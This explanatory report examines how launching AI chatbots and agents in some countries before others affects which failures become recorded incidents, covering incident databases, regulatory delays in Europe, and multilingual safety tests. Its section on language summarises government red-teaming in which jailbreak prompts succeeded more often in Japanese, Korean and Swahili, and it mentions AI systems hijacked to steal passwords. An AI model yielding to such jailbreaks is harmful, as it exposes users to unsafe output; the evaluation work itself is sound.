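# How Launching AI Systems Country by Country Shapes Which Failures Get Observed

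## How does a failure of an AI system become evidence about its safety?

Staged geographic deployment means making a system available in some places before others. Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) do this with both chatbots and driverless cars, partly because of regulation. A launch market is a country, state or city where the system is available at a given stage, and the provider is the company that offers it to users. The order of launch matters for safety because most of what is known about how a system fails in ordinary use comes from places where people already use it, but claims about its safety often cover other places too.

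A recent example is ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI service that lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) said in January that the first users would come from a waitlist and that people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local rules that require extra compliance measures. OpenAI launched the service to users in the United States in July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

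The January launch was staged by both place and user group. A waitlist excludes some people, but they have the same doctors, courts and newspapers as the people it admits. Staging by place excludes a place's doctors, courts and newspapers along with its people, and these institutions detect many of the failures. A provider can also stage a release by capability, with a weaker version first and stronger ones later.

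The best-known early case of releasing an AI system in stages by capability is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to about 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and abusive posts. Between stages, OpenAI and its partners looked for misuse. They found little, but added that states and other skilled actors are hard to monitor. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later cautioned that a staged release may not reveal every use, and proposed that a neutral party choose who gets early access.

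### From a wrong answer to a database entry

Suppose a provider launches a health assistant in one country. A man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the assistant says yes. The combination can cause serious bleeding. This answer is already a failure, meaning an occasion on which the system does or causes something harmful or clearly wrong, whether or not anyone records it. An incident is a failure that someone has recorded in a database, an official report or a provider's own files. Much of what determines whether a failure becomes an incident has little to do with the quality of the assistant.

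First, the man had to be a user. If the provider had not launched in his country, there would have been no conversation and so no wrong answer. Then the assistant had to make the mistake, which might be more or less common in another language or for a medicine with a different brand name.

If the man doubts the answer and leaves the pills in the cupboard, the failure has still occurred, but hardly anyone will hear of it. It also wouldn't normally count as an incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. The database's guide for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), usually classes a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relies on as an "issue" or a product error.

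If he instead takes the pills and arrives at a hospital with a bleeding stomach, the doctor sees a known side effect of two common drugs. She will connect it with the assistant only if he mentions it or she asks where he got the idea. Some trace of the conversation must also survive, but OpenAI, for example, lets people delete chats from its systems within 30 days. The man, his family or the doctor must then tell somebody who will pass the story on, perhaps a regulator or a reporter. If a newspaper prints it, somebody must submit the article to the database, and an editor must decide that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

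Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe this path as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution to AI, the making of a record, disclosure, capture by a database, and fit with the database's scope. The losses multiply. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, one failure in 64 would end as an entry. (Half is an invented figure, and the real proportions surely differ from one filter to the next.)

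A lawsuit from July 2026 shows how long a failure can take to become evidence. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, had asked ChatGPT about his dizzy spells. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that the chatbot eventually stopped recommending a doctor and told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". In July 2025 he entered hospital with a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026) reported his complaint, which alleges negligence, a year later. These are allegations, and the case doesn't show how often such things happen. But a year is a long time in the life of an AI product, and delays also occur outside lawsuits. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database and found a mean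 reporting delay of 170 days.

### Exposure, failure rate and recorded share

Three quantities decide how many incidents appear. Exposure is how much a group uses the system, counted in uses, users or miles. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. The recorded share is the fraction of failures that become incidents. For any group of users:

**expected incidents = exposure × failure rate × recorded share**

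"Expected" means the statistical average, around which the actual count varies. The equation is true by definition, provided that each failure produces at most one incident, so no data could refute it. The total for a country is the sum over its groups. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both reason from the same three factors, but their teams overlap, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation. Both borrow from epidemiology, where the number of recorded cases of a disease likewise depends on how many people encounter it and how many cases doctors detect.

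Invented figures for the health assistant show how the factors trade off against each other.

| Group | Health conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Recorded share | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First market, majority language | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| First market, minority language | 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Country without the assistant | 0 | unknown | 0 | not defined | 0 |

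The assistant fails speakers of the minority language twenty times as often per conversation, yet the expected number of incidents among them is only 0.4. If incidents occur independently, the probability that the database contains none from this group is e^(−0.4), or about two in three. The database would then show no incidents for the group, just as it shows none for the country where the assistant has never run.

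The choice of launch market can change exposure, the failure rate and the share of failures that get recorded. People in countries where the system hasn't launched have no exposure to it, and the first market determines who the early users are. The failure rate can vary because languages, medicines and health services differ between countries. The recorded share depends on local reporters, courts and reporting laws. These effects may be connected. If the rules that lead a provider to delay a launch come with a duty to report harm, the early failures will happen in countries where that duty is weaker.

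A raw count of incidents mixes the three factors, which can't be separated using the count alone. Mengesha and colleagues used outside data to try to separate them for conversations in which people in the United States turned to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the twelve were safety tests or general warnings, but individual cases still rose from two to six. From these counts alone, the technology appears to be getting more dangerous.

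The estimate of exposure starts from OpenAI's published figure that around 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Combined with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, this gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had also published how often its models gave undesired responses. Based on those rates, chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. So failures rose by about two thirds while the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. Database entries grew faster than failures, which implies that a larger share of failures was recorded, probably because the subject had become news.

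These numbers are uncertain because they extend OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, for which the figures may be quite wrong. When the researchers simulated the uncertainties, the combination of rising exposure and falling harm per conversation received a weight of only 58.6%. The example still establishes the weaker point that a count can climb steeply while the failure rate falls.

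Dividing the number of incidents by something other than exposure does not give the failure rate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the monitor's data, reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their ratio to all AI-related news events is stable. The ratio is a reasonable check on whether the rise comes from the press writing more about AI. But it is based on news events rather than uses of AI, so it could stay flat while the failure rate rose or fell.

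### Where the records come from

Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on the news. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that uses language models to sort news events.

Mandatory incident reports go to authorities. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, and California has a narrower duty for a handful of leading developers. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither guarantees the reports will be published. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also lists China as having mandatory reporting, because providers there must report illegal content to the government.

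Providers' logs contain the conversations themselves, so providers can measure how much people use a system, and the logs include many failures that nobody else noticed. Outsiders see only what a provider chooses or has to disclose, such as OpenAI's statement that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week.

These sources count different things as AI incidents, and Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD requires actual harm for an incident and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database also accepts an alleged harm or near harm. AIAAIC (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), as quoted by Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss,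 emergency or crisis.

If a pharmacist stops the man with the sore back at the counter, the failure is a near harm and, with adequate documentation, qualifies for the AI Incident Database. The OECD would call it a hazard. AIAAIC could not count it as an incident until the public learned of it. It would probably not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, whose definition, as quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), covers death, serious harm to health and other kinds of serious damage. In the wider sense given earlier, any failure that someone has recorded, it becomes an incident as soon as anyone writes it down.

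The unit of counting also varies. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 6,173 reports in May 2026. At about the same time, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in it. The second number is lower because editors group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article may become a separate event and a single failure can produce two incidents. When that happens, the proviso behind the identity doesn't hold until someone removes the duplicates.

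### No exposure and no record

Every claim about safety concerns a target population, meaning the people the claim covers, including those the system does not yet serve. If a provider calls its assistant safe for adults everywhere, the target population is adults everywhere, even if all the evidence comes from one country. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the observed cases differ systematically from the cases of interest. Collecting more data reduces random error, but another million conversations with the same users in the same country would not reduce a selection effect.

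Launching an AI system country by country creates selection effects in two ways. Some failures could not occur because nobody in the place or group concerned was using the system. Others occurred but were not recorded, because only a small share of failures was recorded. In both cases, the database has no entry. Abraham and colleagues call the earliest phase of any type of AI incident "no evidenced occurrence" and warn against reading it as proof that no harm has taken place.

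The gaps need different remedies. If hospitals in the first market began to ask patients about chatbots, they would uncover some of the 40 failures among speakers of the minority language, but they would learn nothing directly about the country without the assistant. Evidence about that country has to come from testing the system in local languages and with local medicines, from similar users elsewhere, or from the launch itself. Telling the gaps apart requires exposure figures by place and group. For most types of AI harm, according to Mengesha and colleagues, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public.

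## How far does regulation decide where AI systems are launched first?

Regulation explains many of the cases in which AI systems launch late in Europe, but it explains much less about why the United States so often comes first. Most new AI models reach both places at the same time. The evidence therefore does not fully support the worry that providers choose launch markets with lenient rules, discover the worst problems there and then move to stricter places.

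### Delays to new models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release came out later in the EU and the UK than in the United States, or not at all, and searched public sources for the most likely reason.

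The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. But Europeans rarely had to wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by general ability. The UK never waited, and the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic held back the web app for Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still build applications on that model from the first day.

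GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 of 68 delays and non-releases. Nine others had different main causes, such as too little computing capacity, missing languages or an unfinished product. The total of 68 seems to combine EU and UK cases, since 11% of the 375 releases (about 41) were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7% (about 26) in the UK. A model withheld from both would then count twice, so there were probably fewer than 68 separate decisions. If regulation caused the same share of cases in the EU as in the combined total, it delayed or prevented only around 9% of all releases there.

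The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies train models on personal data. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, singled out the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in comments to Markeviciute for *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Features that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text features. For example, ChatGPT's video and screen sharing launched in the United States in December 2024 and reached the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*.

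GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act delayed any model. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the study's data ended, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, so the study can't show how the Act will affect later launches.

The difference between the EU and the UK is informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If so, a company that launches in the UK first is responding to how regulators apply the law rather than to a more lenient law. However, a company with limited language support would also reach the UK sooner, because the UK is a single English-speaking country and the EU has 24 official languages.

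Delays became rarer over time. Between January and May 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. By then, regulators had clarified some rules, and the companies had turned from research groups into businesses with lawyers and a reason to sell everywhere. Some remaining barriers came from the US. OpenAI and Anthropic offered several models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available model Fable and the restricted model Mythos. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the US government had approved, and released it worldwide only after the government agreed, as it-daily's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work Worldwide* reported. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

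The researchers had to infer the causes in the 56 cases from what companies, regulators and journalists had made public. A dispute with a regulator leaves letters and press statements, while a company short of chips has good reason not to disclose it, so the count may overstate regulation's share. It could also understate that share, because some companies withhold a system without explaining why. The study also addresses only part of the question of where systems launch first, because it measures how far Europe lags behind the United States. A model that reached India or Nigeria late does not count as delayed, and the United States cannot be late by definition.

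### Products reach Europe later than models

Providers often release a model, the trained system itself, everywhere but release the product only in some places. A product connects a model to other things, such as medical records, an email account or the controls of a phone, and each connection can bring in another law. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Eight days earlier it had launched "dots", assistants that keep working between conversations and act through a user's accounts, but had excluded European subscribers to its Pro plan.

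GovAI found no delays in early 2026, but it counted only models, so it missed that ChatGPT Health excluded Europeans that January. The product matters more for studying failures, because a model that can only answer questions can't send the wrong email or buy the wrong ticket.

OpenAI had staggered an agent's release this way before. In January 2025 it released Operator, which carried out tasks in a web browser, to Pro subscribers in the United States. It extended the release to most other countries the following month, but not to the EU. OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent later that year.

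OpenAI expected to expand ChatGPT Health from a small group of early users to all users on the web and Apple devices within weeks, but even the general launch in the United States took half a year.

Google's assistant Gemini Spark can use a person's browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to arrange viewings or start booking a flight. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google extended Spark to more than 160 countries in July 2026 but left out the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Europeans pay the same subscription prices but still had no access on 9 September.

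Meta launched its assistant Muse on 8 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

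Business Premium customers in Europe could use OpenAI's dots two months before European consumers could. OpenAI's September exclusion applied to Pro accounts, and Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported in October that Business Premium customers had access everywhere. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes the expansion of 2 December as the first appearance of dots in Europe, but this is true only for consumers. With *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to all the plans it had withheld in Europe.

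Apple's case is the most public. On 8 June 2026 it introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. The Apple Watch version is also missing there because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. EU users could still expect Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported that Siri AI was still absent from European iPhones on 2 November, and that Apple was also keeping a new home device built around it out of the EU.

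| Product | Left out at first | Access for European consumers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | EEA, Switzerland, UK | None for at least six months |
| Gemini Spark | EEA, Switzerland, UK, Nigeria | Still none on 9 September 2026 |
| Muse | EU | 90 days after the first launch |
| Dots | EEA, Switzerland, UK (Pro plan only) | 64 days after the first launch |
| Siri AI on phones and tablets | EU, China | Still none in the EU on 2 November 2026 |

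Europe's waits for Muse and dots are shorter than the average reporting delay of 170 days that Abraham and colleagues found for autonomous vehicles. If failures of personal agents take about as long to be reported, most of those that occur before the products launch in Europe will enter the databases only after Europeans have begun using them, so European regulators will find few early warnings in the public record.

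### What the list of excluded countries reveals

Laws apply to particular territories, so the places a provider leaves out are a clue to its reasons. Apple's footnote lists exactly the 27 EU member states, and not Norway, Switzerland or the UK, whose data protection laws resemble the EU's. The list fits the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give rivals fair access.

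The split between devices fits the DMA explanation even better. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that Apple can offer Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro because the gatekeeper rules do not cover their operating systems. A person in Lyon with a Mac and an iPhone speaks the same language to both and has the same personal data rights on both, so if language or data protection were the main obstacle, one would expect it to hold up the Mac version too. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers. It indicates that Apple was reacting to the DMA, but it can't show whether Apple was unable or unwilling to comply.

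The DMA cannot by itself explain the other exclusions, because it does not apply in the UK or Switzerland, and ChatGPT Health, Spark and the consumer version of dots all skipped both countries along with the EEA. The GDPR and similar British and Swiss laws cover this same area, and the GDPR gives health data special protection. But many companies treat these countries as one European sales region, and such a company would exclude the same countries even if it had not considered the laws. Neither regulation nor sales regions obviously explain Nigeria's place on Google's list.

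The business exception for dots is another hint that regulation affected the launch. An employer that buys a service like this usually takes on much of the legal responsibility for the personal data its staff enter, while for private subscribers that responsibility stays with the provider. This would make consumer accounts harder to offer under the GDPR, though OpenAI has not given it as the reason.

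### Who delayed Siri AI?

The dispute concerns Article 6(7) of the DMA. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* describes it as a duty to give other companies access to the same operating system features that the gatekeeper's own services use. If Siri AI can read messages and operate other apps on an iPhone, a rival assistant must be able to do so too.

Apple argues that this would be dangerous. It says regulators want any AI system to have nearly unlimited access to a device, including the power to send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing supervision. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It designed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let rival assistants use the same functions more safely. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU at once and introduce the intermediary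 over 18 months, but the Commission refused this and every other proposal.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said the decision was Apple's alone, and that instead of looking for a solution that complied, Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. In the fuller statement reproduced in *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (Markeviciute, 2026), the Commission added that Apple had failed to develop a way of sharing access that met EU privacy and security standards.

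Apple and the Commission agree that launching would bring a duty under the DMA, that Apple wanted 18 months to fulfil it, and that the Commission would not wait. They disagree about whether Apple could have fulfilled it safely on the first day, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the technical proposals. The law and Apple's own choice can both explain the delay, since the DMA made launching on phones more demanding and Apple decided not to launch on those terms.

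One could go further than the Commission and argue that a product that cannot meet a market's law is not ready for that market. Nobody would say that safety rules had delayed a car whose brakes failed the test. This argument is strong where the law protects users from the product, as data protection law largely does, but it is weaker here because Article 6(7) mainly protects competitors. An assistant can be safe for its user and still break the rule. Opening the phone to rival assistants could even add failures that do not occur elsewhere, if Apple is right about the risks. If it is wrong, Apple's safety argument is a convenient defence of its own assistant's privileged position.

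Relations later improved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on 30 June. By early November, Apple itself was describing the cooperation as constructive. A writer at mobiFlip guesses that the European launch will come in spring 2027.

### Four reasons to leave a market until later

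In these launches, providers avoided a few demanding jurisdictions and otherwise went almost everywhere. The simplest explanation is that they avoided those places because the rules there are stricter, and for Siri AI there is good evidence that a specific rule mattered. There is much less evidence that the provider picked the other markets for their leniency. Spark went to more than 160 countries, which can hardly all have lenient rules.

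**Legal uncertainty.** A company may be willing to obey a rule but unable to find out what it requires. Markeviciute reports that many large technology companies complain of "moving goalposts" under the DMA, since the Commission judges each proposed solution as it comes. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so a company that saw a 2% chance of the maximum fine (a figure invented for illustration) would face an expected loss of 0.2% of its turnover. That could easily exceed what a new assistant earns in one region in its first months. Waiting is then sensible even for a company that thinks it probably complies. The difference between the EU and the UK in GovAI's data and the decline in delays as regulators clarified the rules fit this explanation well.

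Withholding a popular product can give a company bargaining power by turning users against a law. Markeviciute notes that the Siri AI delay turned the DMA from a matter for Brussels specialists into a consumer issue, and the delay came shortly after the Commission's three-year review of the law. mobiFlip calls Apple's argument a pretext, arguing that Apple could have offered a version with fewer features, as Google does with Gemini, and probably had not finished the product anyway. The site also suspects that a settlement over alternative app stores eased the talks. If so, more was at stake than access for rival assistants. None of this proves that Apple was seeking leverage, because a company with a sincere grievance would also publicize it. Bargaining pressure also requires publicity, so it is a poor explanation for Spark, which Google left out of Europe without giving a reason.

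Companies also limit launches for reasons other than regulation. OpenAI's managers called dots "compute-heavy", and the company offered them on a cheaper plan after cutting the cost of running them. Its newer model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini. OpenAI also told reporters that it had used early adopters on its Pro plan to make dots more reliable, and it gave a similar reason for starting ChatGPT Health with a small group. Language can also delay a launch. mobiFlip observes that even the test version of Siri AI lacks many languages, including German.

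These are good reasons to start small, but they do not explain why the small group excluded Europeans. If computing capacity is scarce, a provider can cap the number of users or charge more, as OpenAI did. A Pro subscriber in Madrid pays for the same plan as one in Mexico City and needs no more computing power. A provider that wants to learn from early users also has a reason to include Europeans, since a more varied group would teach it more. So capacity and learning probably determined how many people got dots in September, and something else kept European consumers out. The two restrictions ended on the same day in December, but that is not enough to establish whether they were connected.

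National infrastructure is a better non-legal explanation for products that start in a single country. ChatGPT Health gets medical records through b.well, a company that connects American healthcare providers. The credit scores in ChatGPT's finance feature come from Experian, and OpenAI offers that feature only in the United States. To open such a service in France or Japan, OpenAI would need new partners there even if the law were the same.

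### Three launch patterns

Most launches of the past two years follow one of two patterns, and the better documented is to launch first in the United States. Providers' own announcements show this for Operator, the general launch of ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT's finance tools and the option to text one's dot, which OpenAI began testing with American Pro users on 28 October 2026. Gemini Spark's ability to run web errands through Chrome also went first to American subscribers. The reasons for this order are mostly inferred, though the dates are well established. Local partners, the home market and a common language seem at least as important as lenient law.

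Launches that leave out Europe are almost as well documented, and the clearest examples are Spark, dots for consumers and the early access to ChatGPT Health. Other places are sometimes left out too. Spark was not available in Nigeria, and Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, notes that users in China must also wait for the new Siri. Regulation is the most plausible common cause, but only Apple has named a law.

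Regulation can also cause an AI system to launch in Europe first. In July 2026, ChatGPT returned to the messaging service WhatsApp only in the EEA, because the EU had made Meta admit rival chatbots, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Failures in this use of ChatGPT will therefore appear first in Europe.

Among chatbots and agents, the evidence is weakest for the pattern that makes the original worry serious, in which a company pilots a system in a permissive state or a low-income country before launching it elsewhere. The nearest case is ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription that OpenAI launched in India in August 2025 and then extended to more than 70 further countries, including Germany at 8 euros a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings cheaper subscription tier "Go" to more markets*. But OpenAI was testing a price in India, and the plan mainly gave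 people more use of features that subscribers elsewhere already had. Driverless cars are a better place to look for the pattern, since American states set many of their own rules for them.

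## Which failures cannot appear until a system reaches other places?

If Europeans ran into the same failures as Americans, they would lose no safety evidence by waiting 64 days for dots or 90 days for Muse. The wait might even help them, because Americans would find the problems first. This is probably true for many failures. The exceptions are failures that require something the first market lacks, such as a language, a medicine or a badly lit clinic. Early records don't include these failures because they have not happened yet.

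### Language

The most detailed evidence on language comes from a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which started from 699 English prompts. Some were harmless, and others were meant to draw out answers that a model should not give. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules.

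The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran them on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Human annotators for each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

The published results call the models A and B without revealing which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Vij and colleagues describe this as a slight lag, but that understates the difference in failures. If a model answered 90% of English prompts acceptably and 80% of Korean ones (invented figures), Korean speakers would get twice as many unacceptable answers. The published percentages don't show how often the models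 fail in ordinary use, because many of the prompts were meant to provoke bad answers.

Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Japanese and Korean both have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a provider can't assume that one model's good result in a language will hold for another model.

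On privacy, however, English answers were acceptable less often than answers in the best-performing other language, by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B. A company that launched either model first in English would see more privacy failures per conversation than it should expect in some later markets.

The Canadian institute found no significant gap between Cantonese and English. Answers were about as likely to be acceptable only in English as only in Cantonese. But the institute tested Cantonese only on private and sensitive information and on intellectual property, not on the jailbreaking prompts that caused the most trouble in other languages.

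These models are now old, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* dates from February 2025. A smaller and newer test, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), put 75 harmful requests to one open-weight model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). The rates were highest in Swahili and Bengali. If the true English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in 75 attempts would be less than one in a thousand.

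So the difference is unlikely to be luck, but measurement error could explain part of it. One AI model translated the requests and another labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. The paper interprets the gap as what remains after the two years of multilingual safety training that followed an earlier study of GPT-4. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) compared answers to ethical, legal and safety questions across languages and found GPT-5 marginally ahead of other models on harmful prompts. None of the three evaluations includes GPT-6, so they can't show how large the gap is in the newest products.

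Some failures in other languages occur on harmless requests. When the institutes asked one model in Telugu about the family of a man in Yokohama, it replied with a barely comprehensible passage about a film star. This did no harm in a test, but a health assistant that answered somebody with chest pain this way would have failed badly.

Any of these failures could occur in an American launch, because the United States has speakers of all ten languages in the joint test. But few people there would use the product in Swahili or Telugu, so a provider might see only a handful of failures in those languages and take them for noise. A language goes entirely unused only when the product does not support it or the provider restricts the first stage to English.

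Testing in advance can fill part of this gap, but only for failures that somebody thought to test for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis, but did not choose the models or define the measures. The prompts came from English and Japanese datasets. Such a test can measure how often a familiar failure recurs in Swahili, but it is poorly suited to finding one that only a Kenyan would have thought to look for. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

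### Answers that are right in one country and wrong in another

The same answer can be correct in the first market and dangerous elsewhere. Advice to call 911 in an emergency is right in Chicago, but in Lisbon the number is 112. Blood sugar meters usually show milligrams per decilitre in the US and millimoles per litre, a unit 18 times as large, in Britain. A reading of 30 is dangerously low on the American scale and dangerously high on the British one, and the two conditions need opposite treatments.

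Official documents and elections have the same problem. Nearly every US state requires citizens to register before they can vote, while Germany puts resident citizens on the electoral roll automatically. A chatbot that told US voters they didn't need to register could keep someone from voting, a more serious error than telling German voters to register, which would cause some confusion.

The joint test included a case of this kind by accident. One of its prompts was written on the assumption that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was still under copyright. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. In Britain the copyright runs until the end of 2035, so the same answer from the same model could be a failure there but acceptable in Canada.

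The emergency, blood sugar and voting examples show how these mistakes can happen, but they are not evidence that current chatbots often make them. A capable model with access to the user's location will usually give the right emergency number. Mistakes are more likely when the model has to guess the country or when the local fact is obscure.

Tools for spotting deepfakes, which are fake or altered recordings of real people, can work less well in some places because of their training data. A detector learns to separate real from fake by studying examples, so it has less to learn from for faces, voices and languages that were rare among them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 801* records that detectors built mainly around English and Western faces were reportedly less accurate on manipulated material from elsewhere. During an election, a fact-checker who relies on such a tool might accept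 a forgery as real or dismiss a genuine recording. The entry rests on a single 2024 WIRED article and gives no error rates, so it is evidence that accuracy was lower but not of how much lower.

Testing the detector on American politicians would not have exposed this weakness. To find it, the developers would have needed recordings from the other countries, or users there.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

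The best-documented example of local conditions causing failures is older and involves a medical system. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, but doctors can usually treat it if they catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for review, and results could take ten weeks. Google had built a system that could detect the disease in less than ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

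For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and, as a safety feature, designed it to reject any picture too poor to judge reliably. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The system rejected many of the blurred or dark pictures as "ungradable", and the clinic then told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Nurses wasted time retaking photographs. The system also had to upload each image to Google's servers, and one nurse said slow internet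 had limited her clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

A laboratory test could easily miss all this. Accuracy measured on the images a system grades leaves out the images it rejects, and a laboratory test involves no patients who lose a day's pay to travel to another clinic.

Once the researchers had seen the problem, part of the remedy was a simple change to the protocol. Instead of automatically referring every patient whose images were ungradable, the team had eye specialists review the images alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

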